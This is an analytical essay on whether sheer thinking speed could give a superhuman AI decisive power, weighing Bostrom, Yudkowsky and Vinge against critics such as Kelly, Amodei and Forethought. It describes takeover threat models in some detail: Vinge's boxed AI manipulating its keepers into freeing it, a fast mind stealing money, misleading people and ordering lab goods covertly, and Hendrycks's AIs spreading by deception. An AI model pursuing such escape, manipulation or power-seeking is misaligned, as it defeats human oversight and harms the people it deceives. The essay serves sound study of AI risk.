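# Thinking speed as a source of power for a superhuman AI

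## What it means for a mind to think faster

Speed is one of several ways an artificial intelligence could surpass people. A program that reasoned no better than a human, but a thousand times faster, would finish a year's thinking in under nine hours. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a system a speed superintelligence. Its speed-up factor is how many times faster than a human it does the same thinking. Writers often put this factor at a million, by comparing the speeds of electronic circuits and nerve cells.

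Some of these writers hold that a large enough factor would bring power by itself, even if the AI were no cleverer than people. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. An AI could think a million times faster than a person.
2. It would therefore make discoveries in physics, medicine and economics at a matching rate, centuries' worth in days.
3. It could trade those discoveries for whatever it wanted, or withhold them from anyone who refused its terms.
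4. This would give it decisive power over everyone else.

In a 2016 talk summarised in *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016), the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris imagined a machine no smarter than a team of MIT researchers but running a million times faster. He estimated that it would do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work in a week. He called the race to build one "winner-take-all", because a six-month lead would amount to 500,000 years. In Davey's account, Harris doesn't explain how the machine's discoveries would lead to dominance. One way is by trading and withholding them.

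Critics dispute every step of this argument. On the millionfold speedup, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, object that clock speed alone does not determine a processor's performance, and that brains do far more of their work in parallel. On the claim that discovery would speed up to match, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *From AGI to ASI*, point out that digital researchers thinking at superhuman speed would still have to wait for their experiments. On trade, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), thought an economically dominant firm more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with stealing the world's resources. On decisive power, he argued that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's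 militaries even if it became a thousand times more productive.

### A faster baker, more bakers, a better baker

In *Superintelligence 5*, Grace, who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book, compared the different ways of being more intelligent to the ways a baker can improve, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. Suppose a bakery has an order for one wedding cake. If the baker's hands move ten times faster, the mixing and icing take a tenth of the time. Hiring nine more bakers helps much less with that order, because nobody can ice a tier before it is baked, though the bakery could now make ten cakes by the evening. A master confectioner may work no faster than the other ten and still make sugar flowers that they would not manage in a year of trying.

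The baker's quick hands stand for serial speed, which is how fast one chain of thought runs when each step depends on the one before. The extra bakers stand for parallel copies, many instances of an AI working at the same time. The confectioner's skill stands for quality of thinking, the ability to solve problems that a weaker mind could not solve in any practical amount of time.

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, and Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing thinking system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

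Running a mind faster and running more copies of it both increase the amount of thinking done per day, but only speed shortens a chain of reasoning that cannot be divided up. A million copies at a factor of ten do as much thinking in total as one mind at a factor of ten million. If an indivisible chain of reasoning would take a person ten years, each copy needs a year to complete it, while the single fast mind needs about half a minute. *Superintelligence 5* gives the everyday example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. (This overstates the gain from speed, since the search engine replies no faster than before.) Grace suspected that a fast mind could do anything a comparable crowd could do, at least as well, because it need not split up the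 task and loses less to communication. She considered one exception, that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but partly withdrew it because one fast mind could try different approaches in turn.

Quality of thought is harder to quantify than speed. Grace saw no obvious way to multiply it by a factor, and *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, complains that he never defines intelligence in a measurable way. Speed can be measured with a stopwatch, provided that the thinking is the same, which may be part of its appeal in these arguments. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) also distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence.

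Most descriptions of advanced AI combine speed, ability and number of copies. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, pictures a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he compares it to a country of 50 million geniuses. He writes in one sentence of that essay that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans and that the country takes ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. Those figures are far apart, and Fortune (2026), reporting on the essay, wrote only of "superhuman speed". Genewein and colleagues count a system as superintelligent if it outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and add that it should do so perhaps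 ten times faster. If a system like either of these came to dominate the world, nobody could tell from the outcome how much its speed had contributed. To isolate the effect of speed, one has to hold ability at the human level and the number of copies at one.

Bostrom argued that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so they differ in what they can do directly but could achieve the same things in the long run. For example, a fast mind of ordinary ability might spend its first subjective centuries designing a better mind.

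### What counts as decisive

The power at the end of the argument is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. A drug company with the only cure for a disease has leverage, because its customers lose more than it does if there is no deal. That gets it better terms, but nothing close to world domination. An AI that wrecked civilisation and was destroyed in the process would not have had a decisive strategic advantage either.

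Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, notes that a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Readers of *Superintelligence 7* disagreed about whether the American monopoly on atomic bombs in 1945 was enough. One thought that the United States could have used it to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

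The first step of the argument compares an AI's speed with a human's, but that factor is the wrong one to use in the last step. An AI a million times faster than people has no speed advantage over a rival AI that is equally fast.

### Seconds and centuries

Subjective time is time measured by how much thinking a mind gets done. It equals calendar time multiplied by the mind's speed relative to a human's, so a mind that thinks 100 times faster than a human goes through 100 subjective days in one calendar day.

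| Speed-up factor | A subjective year takes | An eight-hour day holds | Waiting one second feels like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.5 days | 80 hours (about 3 days) | 10 seconds |
| 100 | 3.65 days | 800 hours (about a month) | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | about 9 years | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | about 900 years | 11.5 days |

Bostrom's own illustrations fit the table fairly well. In a passage that Milan (2024) reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*, he imagines a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software. At 10,000 times the speed of the original it reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it gets through a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. (He also has it watch a dropped teacup sink towards the carpet for several hours. A cup takes a little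 under half a second to fall a metre, so at 10,000 an hour and a quarter is nearer the mark.)

These are years of thinking around the clock. Human researchers work about 2,000 hours a year, so a mind thinking a million times faster would do 4,000 years of their work in an eight-hour day. But Harris's 20,000 years in a week are calendar years, rounded up from 19,000.

Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed implies a much smaller advantage. A six-month lead would amount to between five and 50 subjective years, compared with Harris's half a million. Five extra years of thought is a serious head start for a laboratory or a general staff, but gaps of that size separate competitors today.

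The last column of the table matters as much as the others because everything outside the fast mind keeps its old pace. Genewein and colleagues describe a speculation of Hutter's in which digital minds live in a simulated world that speeds up with them. The only change they might notice is the physical world slowing almost to a halt. A twelve-hour overnight culture of bacteria lasts five subjective days at a factor of 10 and some 1,400 subjective years at a factor of a million. Ordinary computers also seem slower to the fast mind. At a factor of a million, a computer that performs three billion steps a second performs only three thousand per subjective second, and a program that runs for one minute means a wait of almost two subjective years. Even research done entirely on computers can therefore involve a lot of waiting.

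### Amdahl's law

How much that waiting costs is a question with an exact answer. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, argued in 1967 that adding processors to a machine helps only with the part of a job that the processors can share, and the rule that now bears his name covers any task of which only a part gets faster. Let p be the share of the task that is thinking, and s the speed-up factor. If the whole task used to take one unit of time, the thinking now takes p/s, the rest still takes 1 − p, and

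total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the total speedup approaches, but never exceeds, 1/(1 − p). In the bakery, if a cake takes five hours, including half an hour in the oven, then p is 0.9. A baker with infinitely fast hands would deliver it in half an hour, ten times faster than before.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in a research project. If a project takes nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments that nobody can hurry, a mind that thinks 10 times faster finishes it in 1.9 years, and one that thinks 100 times faster finishes it in about 13 months. At a million times faster, the thinking takes less than five minutes, but the project still takes just over a year. Going from 100 to a million times faster therefore saves only about a month.

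| Share of the task that is thinking (p) | Total speed-up at s = 10 | At s = 100 | At s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 91 | 999 |

The second step of the argument, that discoveries arrive at a rate that matches the thinking, holds as stated only if p is almost exactly 1. To get even half the benefit of a million-fold factor, a ten-year project could include no more than about five minutes of waiting. Some pure mathematics may come close to that, but medicine does not, and economics probably does not either, because it studies a society living in real time.

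Amodei makes the same point without the formula when he writes that a major project, such as a cure for cancer, may have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot reduce. But he also expects intelligence to find ways around its bottlenecks over time, for instance by learning from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. The main weakness of using Amdahl's law as an objection is that it treats the task as fixed, whereas a mind with time to spare can look for a different method that shortens the year of waiting. A better method can save more time than faster thinking. If an AI a hundred times faster than a human cut the year of experiments to a month, it would finish the ten-year project in about nine weeks, while an AI a million times faster that left the experiments unchanged would need the full year.

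## The view that speed alone could be decisive

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made an early version of the case in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), while discussing whether people could safely confine a superhuman AI and use its advice. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house with only a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years of your own time, you would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free.

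Vinge used "weakly superhuman" for what Bostrom later called a speed superintelligence. The prisoner in his thought experiment escapes by advising his masters, without discovering or trading anything. If the masters take three minutes to read a page and reply, the prisoner has more than five years to prepare the next one. This route to power depends much less on the outside world than centuries of new physics would. But the extra time is Vinge's only reason for thinking the masters would follow the advice, and it doesn't help against a listener who has decided to refuse.

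### Neurons and processors

Vinge chose a million as an illustration. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has probably done most to develop the argument, derived the same figure from physics. He wrote in *True Sources of Disagreement*, a blog post from December 2008, that neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors and send signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He added that each operation at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, gives off about a million times as much heat as thermodynamics requires for a one-bit operation at room temperature. He concluded that it should be physically possible to run a brain a million times faster without shrinking or cooling it.

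The conclusion depends on all three comparisons. If the switches sped up but the signals did not, distant parts of the brain would spend nearly all their time waiting for signals from each other. A brain that uses 20 watts would use 20 megawatts at a million times the speed, unless each operation also used less energy.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared how fast brains and computers process and transmit signals. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor of the time ran at about two billion cycles a second (2 gigahertz), ten million times faster. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, while light travels at 300 million metres a second, 2.5 million times faster.

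These ratios do not directly give a speed of thought. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, cites a rule of thumb from neuroscience that anything a person does in one second can involve at most a hundred steps in sequence, because neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. Billions of neurons may work on each step. At one cycle per step, a 2-gigahertz processor would complete a hundred steps in 50 nanoseconds. In practice each step would need many cycles, which is another reason clock rate is a poor measure of thinking speed, as *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argues.

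Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make some allowance for this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by supposing that it takes 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike. They still estimate that existing hardware could produce human-quality thinking at 10,000 times human speed. That is a hundredth of Yudkowsky's earlier figure, though they expect better algorithms and chips to raise it. At 10,000 times human speed, Vinge's prisoner has three weeks between exchanges instead of five years, which is still ample time to draft a page.

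The AI researcher Andrew Critch used a far higher factor. In a 2022 post, he reasoned that transistors fire about 10 million times faster than brain cells, so digital minds might one day run 10 million times faster than people. At that speed, an AI would experience almost four months in one second. Critch wrote that people would look like stationary objects to such minds, much as plants or rocks do to us. He suggested showing sceptics a video of people slowed down about a hundredfold, then asking them to picture a year in which AIs all over the world decide and act for 10 million subjective years.

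Critch's picture describes an AI's decisions better than its actions. A light signal needs about 67 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth, which is more than a week at the speedup he assumes. Motors and valves are slower still, so most of the AI's own equipment would look as motionless to it as people do.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, focuses on how fast AIs could change from one generation to the next. He imagines AIs that copy and modify their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, so that millions or billions of generations pass within one human lifetime. Because companies and countries compete, the versions that get results would spread, including those that do so by deceiving people and seeking power. People would hand decisions to the AIs to keep up with rivals, and drop their checks on them for efficiency.

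In this account, AIs gain power because people give it to them, and speed is only part of the reason people do. Hendrycks's AIs are also cheaper than people, more capable and very numerous, and he thinks a single AI is unlikely to leap ahead of all the others overnight. A thousand modifications an hour would not produce a thousand rounds of selection an hour, because a version that spreads by winning customers has to wait for them to choose it.

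### Learning a lot from a little

All these comparisons concern how fast a mind can think. They don't explain how it could learn about the world faster than events unfold. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, dismisses the idea that it could as "thinkism". Vinge argued that thinking can replace trial and error. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected a mind that ran these mental trials much faster to outpace people in the same way.

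Mental trials are only as good as the knowledge behind them, so their value depends heavily on how much a mind can learn from a few observations. Yudkowsky answers with a story, *That Alien Message*, published in May 2008. It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one every second, each becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, so every change delivers one bit. Astronomers soon notice that the bits come in groups of 32. After about five hours the pattern roughly repeats, which suggests a grid with 512 groups to a row. The changes stop after seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits.

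Physicists and cryptographers spend the next ten years on this one grid and are left with two theories. Either the grid is a flat image of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it comes from a cellular automaton, a simple program that updates a grid of cells by fixed rules. To guard against theories that merely fit data already seen, people show gifted students only the first 32 rows and test whether the students' models predict the other 224.

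Then a second grid arrives. Within its first 128 bits, it is clear that the objects in the five-dimensional space have moved slightly and that none of the leading automaton theories fits. The third grid arrives ten years later and shows how the movement changes, which forces a major revision of the equations. The fourth adds little, and from the fifth onwards the grids look much as everyone expects. The grids are in effect frames of a video, and three were enough to work out much of the mechanics of another universe.

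In the rest of the story, people come to believe that they live in a simulation and that the grids show the world of the beings who run it. These aliens turn out to be not very intelligent. The humans study alien psychology, pretend to be stupid, and wait a million years for a chance to reply. They persuade the aliens to give them internet access, learn more from alien physics papers than the aliens had, and get alien laboratories to make them fast tools, all in what is three days for the aliens.

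Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching webcam footage of a falling apple would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

He accepts that data limit what anyone can infer. Each additional bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Repeated data count only once, and a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. Twenty perfectly informative bits can therefore pick one theory out of about a million equally likely ones. By this reasoning, even a few thousand informative bits would be plenty to single out a short set of equations.

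The story therefore assumes that the true equations are short and that the pictures contain evidence of them. This assumption is reasonable for the laws of motion, since moving objects visibly obey them. But a video of an apple contains almost no information about which drugs damage the human liver. Learning that would require different data, however long someone thought about the apple.

It is also hard to say how much of the humans' success comes from speed, because the story combines speed with numbers and ability. Half a billion years in three alien days is a speed-up factor of about 60 billion. The story would still work with a much smaller factor, because the humans spend most of that time waiting for the aliens, but it would not work without the scientists. If 100,000 of them worked on the first grid for those ten years, a single mind thinking a million times faster than a human would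 need about a year to do as much thinking, and would have to be able to do everything that the best of them could. Yudkowsky ends the story by remarking that the humans were both smarter and faster than the aliens.

### How a fast mind would act

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky addresses the objection that a fast mind with slow hands can't do much. He compares such a mind to a fast human civilisation locked in a box with a slow internet connection, rather than to a fast spirit trapped in a statue. The connection gives the mind access to people, laboratories and markets, which can act as its hands. It can earn or steal money, hire or mislead people, and order goods from companies that don't know who the customer is.

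All of these work at their usual pace. If a laboratory delivers in 72 hours, as some did at the time, a mind sped up by a factor of a million would wait 8,200 subjective years. The mind can do little about the first wait, so its best choice is to order whatever will shorten the later ones.

How much this helps depends on how quickly the tools improve. Suppose the first tool takes a week to obtain, and each tool makes the wait for the next one half as long. The waits of 7 days, 3.5 days, 1.75 days and so on never add up to more than two weeks, however many tools the mind makes. If each tool cut the next wait by nine-tenths, the total would stay below eight days. But if the tools didn't speed each other up, ten of them would take ten weeks, however fast the mind could think.

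Yudkowsky expected AI to improve rapidly. In a chapter drafted in 2006 and published in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he imagined an AI that goes from working out how proteins fold to building molecular nanotechnology, tiny machines that build things atom by atom and can copy themselves. He guessed that this might take about a week, and thought that a mind running a million times faster than a human's might well use that week to find a quicker way. After that, events would move at the AI's pace, and it would not need blackmail or economic pressure. This version doesn't need the third step of the four-step argument, because the AI may trade to get its first tools but doesn't have to bargain with anyone once it has them.

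The 2013 paper is more cautious. Yudkowsky concedes that doubling the thinking speed of all astronomers would just make them twice as frustrated about telescope time. But he points out that most laboratories close overnight so that researchers can sleep, and infers that thinking holds back most fields more than equipment does. That evidence supports a much smaller speed-up than the argument needs, because equipment that is idle for two-thirds of the day could do only three times as much work before it became the bottleneck.

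Yudkowsky also wrote that if AI could predict the structure of proteins by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. In 2023, Hendrycks listed protein folding among the problems that AI had already solved. Molecular nanotechnology did not follow. Yudkowsky can reply that a program that predicts protein shapes is not a general mind that could have used them. Still, folding seems to have been a smaller part of the problem than he thought.

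A better argument for speed holds even for speedups far below a millionfold. Yudkowsky notes that governments take weeks or months to react, and individuals seconds or minutes. A mind thinking 120 times as fast as a human could finish a plan that needs ten years of human thought in a month. So a government could face a finished plan before it had responded to the first sign of one. Carrying out the plan would still take as long as its physical steps do, which gives the government another chance to respond.

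### Enough by itself, or a way to better minds

Few of these writers think that speed is enough by itself. Harris comes close with his machine that is faster but no smarter than the MIT researchers, and so does Critch, who thought that many of the risks arise just because people are so slow. Vinge doubted that speed was enough. He expected a weakly superhuman mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which is still tens of thousands of subjective years if it runs a million times faster than a human. He also doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand dog years, would ever reach a human insight. He complained that most speculation was about minds that are merely faster, and thought the best guesses about the future would come from considering minds that are better than human ones.

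Human thinking, unlike a dog's, has produced all of science when given enough time. But Yudkowsky points out that some people probably can't understand linear algebra. Such a person, if immortal and given unlimited paper, could in principle simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand and still not understand it. The simulated von Neumann would understand it, though, so a fast enough mind could get right answers that it doesn't understand itself. Doing this by hand would be hopelessly slow. At Yudkowsky's crude figure of 10^16 operations a second for a brain, someone sped up a million times who does one operation per subjective second would need about 300 calendar years to simulate one second of von Neumann's thought. A fast mind would have to build the better mind and run it on a computer to benefit from it.

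By 2013, Yudkowsky had come to think that faster hardware was unlikely to be a key factor in an intelligence explosion, in which AIs design ever better AIs. He expected most of the gains to come from better algorithms, because an AI can rewrite software without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky still thought time mattered more than the number of people. In *True Sources of Disagreement* he wrote that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred could do in a hundred years. The 2013 paper adds the case of Intel, which had not tried to bring out new chips twice as fast by doubling its research staff. It also describes a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves. The match is poor evidence for speed, however, because Kasparov won by being the better player and, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, was also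 reading the other side's discussions.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* keeps the comparison of neurons and transistors, but its case no longer depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares define a superintelligence by how well it predicts and steers events. Yudkowsky's earlier chapter similarly traces human power over other animals to general intelligence. Humans beat lions by inventing weapons, which lions couldn't do. Faster neurons don't explain this, since a lion's fire at much the same rate as a human's. The rise of humans over other species, the usual precedent for an AI takeover, is therefore a precedent for better thinking rather than faster thinking.

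If speed matters mainly because it leads to better minds, the AI only needs to make fast progress in AI research and can leave medicine and economics for later. The time it takes to train and test new systems, and the supply of computers to run them on, would then limit its progress.

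## The view that experiments and the physical world set the pace

Kelly rejects the whole idea because of waits like these. In *Thinkism*, a late 2008 post on his blog The Technium, he imagines that an AI smarter than any person appears on the web one day in 2045. He guesses that "not much" would happen the next day. The AI, he argues, could read everything ever published about the cell and still not know how cells age, because nobody has done the experiments that would show it. It could not get fusion working within a day by thinking over every past nuclear experiment. Physicists a thousand times smarter than ours would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

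Some of the data a fast mind would need do not exist yet, and the experiments that would supply them run in what Kelly calls calendar time. Thinking faster does not make a cell divide faster, for example. Extra thinking cannot directly supply the missing data or speed up these experiments, but it might reduce how much data the mind needs or identify an experiment that takes less time. Most of the replies to Kelly are about how much this could help.

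His fusion example is weaker than the one about ageing, where the knowledge itself is missing. Physicists already have good equations for a hot plasma, so a fast mind might design a better reactor from existing knowledge, but it would still have to wait for the reactor to be built.

Kelly was attacking hopes for a smarter AI, and a machine that is only faster would have less to offer. But he doesn't deny that AI will speed up science, perhaps a great deal. His claim is that there will be no instant discoveries in the minute, hour, day or year after it appears, which leaves open whether they will come within ten years. In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, another post on the same theme, he adds that persistence matters as well as intelligence, since the researchers who win are sometimes those who keep doing the experiment until it works. A tireless machine would have plenty of persistence, but it would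 still have to wait for each attempt.

### Anissimov's reply

The futurist writer Michael Anissimov answered Kelly in *Think Twice* (2013). He concedes that science needs experiments, and that biology has needed many millions of them. But he thinks people make poor use of the results they already have, and that a better-organised mind could also run experiments much faster.

He supports the first of these claims with examples from history. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet the first recorded flight took place in 1783. Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, a bronze astronomical calculator with about 30 gears, around 100 BC, and more than 1,400 years passed before anyone made something as intricate. Amodei gives a better example from modern biology. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system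 of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. These examples do count against Kelly, because in each of them what was missing was an idea. They don't show how common such cases are, since anyone listing missed inventions will pick ones for which everything else was already available.

Anissimov also argues that people need less data than they suppose. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of six by seven pixels, which holds about 168 bits. But they had all seen Napoleon before, so they needed only enough information to pick out his face from those they remembered. Yudkowsky's claim that 20 bits can single out one theory in a million also assumes that the right theory is already on the list of candidates. A lot of extra thinking time would help in drawing up that list, but nobody knows how long the list would have to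 be for ageing.

Anissimov cites the Second World War as evidence that research can speed up even when experiments are slow. By his count, the war produced radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers in six years, though radar and the jet engine are older than the war. He estimates that innovation went three or four times faster than before, and credits money, more scientists, harder work and close contact between gifted people. An AI could arrange all of these for itself, but even whole war economies got only a three- or fourfold speedup from them.

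He then suggests four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, get more out of each one, run many at once, and choose the most useful ones. Instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, one could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond inside a tiny vacuum chamber and run thousands of trials in the time of one. This works only up to a point, because the time an object takes to fall is proportional to the square root of the height. A drop a million times shorter than the tower's 55 metres, about a twentieth of a millimetre, takes a thousandth of the time. To match a mind a million times faster than ours, the drop would have to be a trillion times shorter than the tower, less than the width of an atom.

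Running experiments side by side doesn't make each one finish sooner. Anissimov describes a robotic system that performs 1,536 chemical tests at once, using 23 nanolitres of each compound, and imagines warehouses of such machines running hundreds of millions. If the cells in those tests need three days to respond, the results still take three days. The warehouses would help an AI test a million hypotheses at once, but not when each test depends on the result of the one before.

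Anissimov's main hope is simulation. Once tests have confirmed a model of some part of the world, a fast mind can run the model instead of doing more experiments, much as engineers now design a bridge by calculation. Kelly had already objected that researchers must test the models too, at the pace of whatever the models describe, and Anissimov accepts this. They still disagree about how many tests a model needs before anyone can rely on it, and the number surely differs between a bridge and a liver. Simulation also takes a lot of computing power. By Anissimov's own account, huge computers at the time could follow only a few hundred atoms for a few microseconds. He expected AI-built nanocomputers to do far better, but they are among the inventions that simulation is supposed to speed up.

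Anissimov's best point concerns ageing. Kelly assumes that ending it requires a thorough understanding of the cell, but Anissimov thinks it would be enough to repair damage faster than it builds up, which might take much less knowledge. Researchers would still have to test whether the repairs work, and it would take decades to confirm that a treatment adds 50 years to people's lives. Amodei, who expects AI to double the human lifespan, admits in a footnote that it might do so before anyone knows it has. A reliable biological marker of ageing would let researchers judge a treatment much sooner, and he guesses that such a marker may be what the field needs most.

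Much of the reply is about cleverness rather than speed. Anissimov suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn, and he compares people with squirrels. Like Vinge's dog, a squirrel that thought a million times faster would make little progress in immunology.

### A year in a day

In the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*, the heroes train in a room called the Hyperbolic Time Chamber, where a year passes for every day outside. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* what people would do with such a room, and concludes that its 365-fold speed-up would change surprisingly little.

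The main problem is that the occupants save none of their own time. They age a year inside and die a year earlier by the outside calendar, so someone who went in for a few weeks of outside time to earn a dozen doctorates would come out middle-aged. Nobody can leave or send a message before the year is up, and the occupants have only the food, medicine and equipment they carried in. A researcher whose hard drive fails, or who needs an answer from a colleague outside, may wait most of a year for a replacement or a reply. Small groups cut off from criticism also tend to pursue ideas that lead nowhere.

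Gwern does find some uses for the chamber. A hedge fund might pay millions to give its analysts a year's head start on the market, and Google could send in its Android programmers to fix a year's worth of bugs. But their many patches would still need testing in the real world, which is another example of Amdahl's law. Even some computing jobs would gain little, because a company can often get the same result by running 365 cheap servers for a day.

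Gwern gives four reasons why a human mind copied into a computer and run 365 times faster would be better off than a person in the chamber. First, it can stay in touch with the world. A web page that takes a second to load would seem to take six minutes, which is annoying but much better than waiting up to a year, and the mind can work on something else or slow itself down in the meantime. Second, it can use ordinary power stations and chip factories, so it doesn't need an entire economy inside the chamber with it. Third, because it is software, it can do things people can't, such as copy itself. Fourth, it doesn't age, so earning the dozen doctorates would use up only computing time. He suspects that people who mock the power of "brains in a box" are picturing the chamber, with all its handicaps, rather than a computer with an internet connection.

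This is a fair criticism of some sceptics, but it doesn't answer Kelly's objection that cells are slow, which has little to do with isolation. The chamber handles that problem better than the computer does, because everything inside it speeds up, including the animals. Gwern notes that scientists could use it to study ageing in primates, and thinks this is the one use that might change society. Monkeys in the chamber would grow old in a month or so of outside time, while an AI sped up by the same factor would have to watch ordinary monkeys grow old over decades.

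### A century in a decade

Amodei rejects both the view that a superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little. Borrowing an idea from economics, he argues that more intelligence adds little to a field that is short of something else, just as more pilots add little to an air force that is short of planes. He names five things that could run short or get in the way.

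Besides the speed of the outside world, he lists four other limits. The first is a lack of data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them. The second is complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so if they double every day, measurements a million times more precise extend the forecast by only 20 days. The third is human institutions, because laws, habits and fears have held back technologies that worked, including nuclear power and supersonic flight. The fourth, and the only one of the five he treats as absolute, is physical law, which limits how fast anything can travel and how many transistors fit on a chip.

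For biology, he predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He reasons that more than half of all progress in the field comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as CRISPR or a better microscope. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck, and most of the discoveries don't depend on one another. More talent could therefore produce them at least ten times faster.

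Amodei is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. Both are accelerations of at least a hundredfold, so his doubt must be about the delay at the start rather than the average rate. If an important advance takes three years of experiments that must run one after another, and an AI runs a thousand such projects at once, they may yield almost nothing in the first year and an enormous amount in the third. This timing is bad for an AI that hopes to exploit a short lead, because it needs the results early.

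Amodei points out that clinical trials go faster when a treatment works very well, because much of their length comes from measuring small benefits. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks they arguably should have done it in about two. Even two months would be more than 160,000 subjective years for an AI that thinks a million times faster than a human.

The research organisation Forethought reaches a similar forecast for technology as a whole in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In its model, research effort has diminishing returns because ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, and because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. On these assumptions, a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow at least 600-fold over that decade. In Forethought's conservative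 scenario, effort grows ten-million-fold over the decade but produces only a little over 300 years of progress, an average acceleration of about thirtyfold, even before any allowance for slow experiments. A single very fast mind would avoid the duplication, but it would still run out of easy ideas.

Forethought replies to the objection about experiments that overall progress is an average, which no single slow field can hold back. Mathematics, computer science and subjects that rely on simulation could advance quickly even if medicine did not advance at all. It adds that if experiments were scarce, it would be worth spending millions of years of thought on designing each one and analysing its results. To be cautious, its calculation requires ten times more research effort to make up for slow experiments and scarce equipment. That figure is a guess, and it assumes that enough extra thinking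 can always make up for missing experiments. This assumption fails when a project has to wait for a result.

Both forecasts describe very fast change, but far less than a million-fold speedup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical in which the past century runs ten times faster from 1925. People reach the moon by mid-1929, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project starts, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. At a million times the historical pace, the crisis would last just over a second and the whole century 53 minutes. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, published by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, mentions change becoming 10 or even 100 times faster. A million is ten thousand times the higher of those figures.

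Amodei and Forethought also attribute their tenfold speedups to much more than thinking speed. Both assume a very large number of AIs, and Amodei's are also smarter than people. If all of that together makes biology ten times faster, speed alone, in one mind of human ability, should speed it up by less.

### A data centre without customers

AI research seems to avoid much of this, because it needs no cell cultures or laboratory animals. Many in the industry think companies can automate AI research first and the automated researchers will then work out everything else, perhaps without leaving the data centre. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that this approach would produce machines that only seem superintelligent. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

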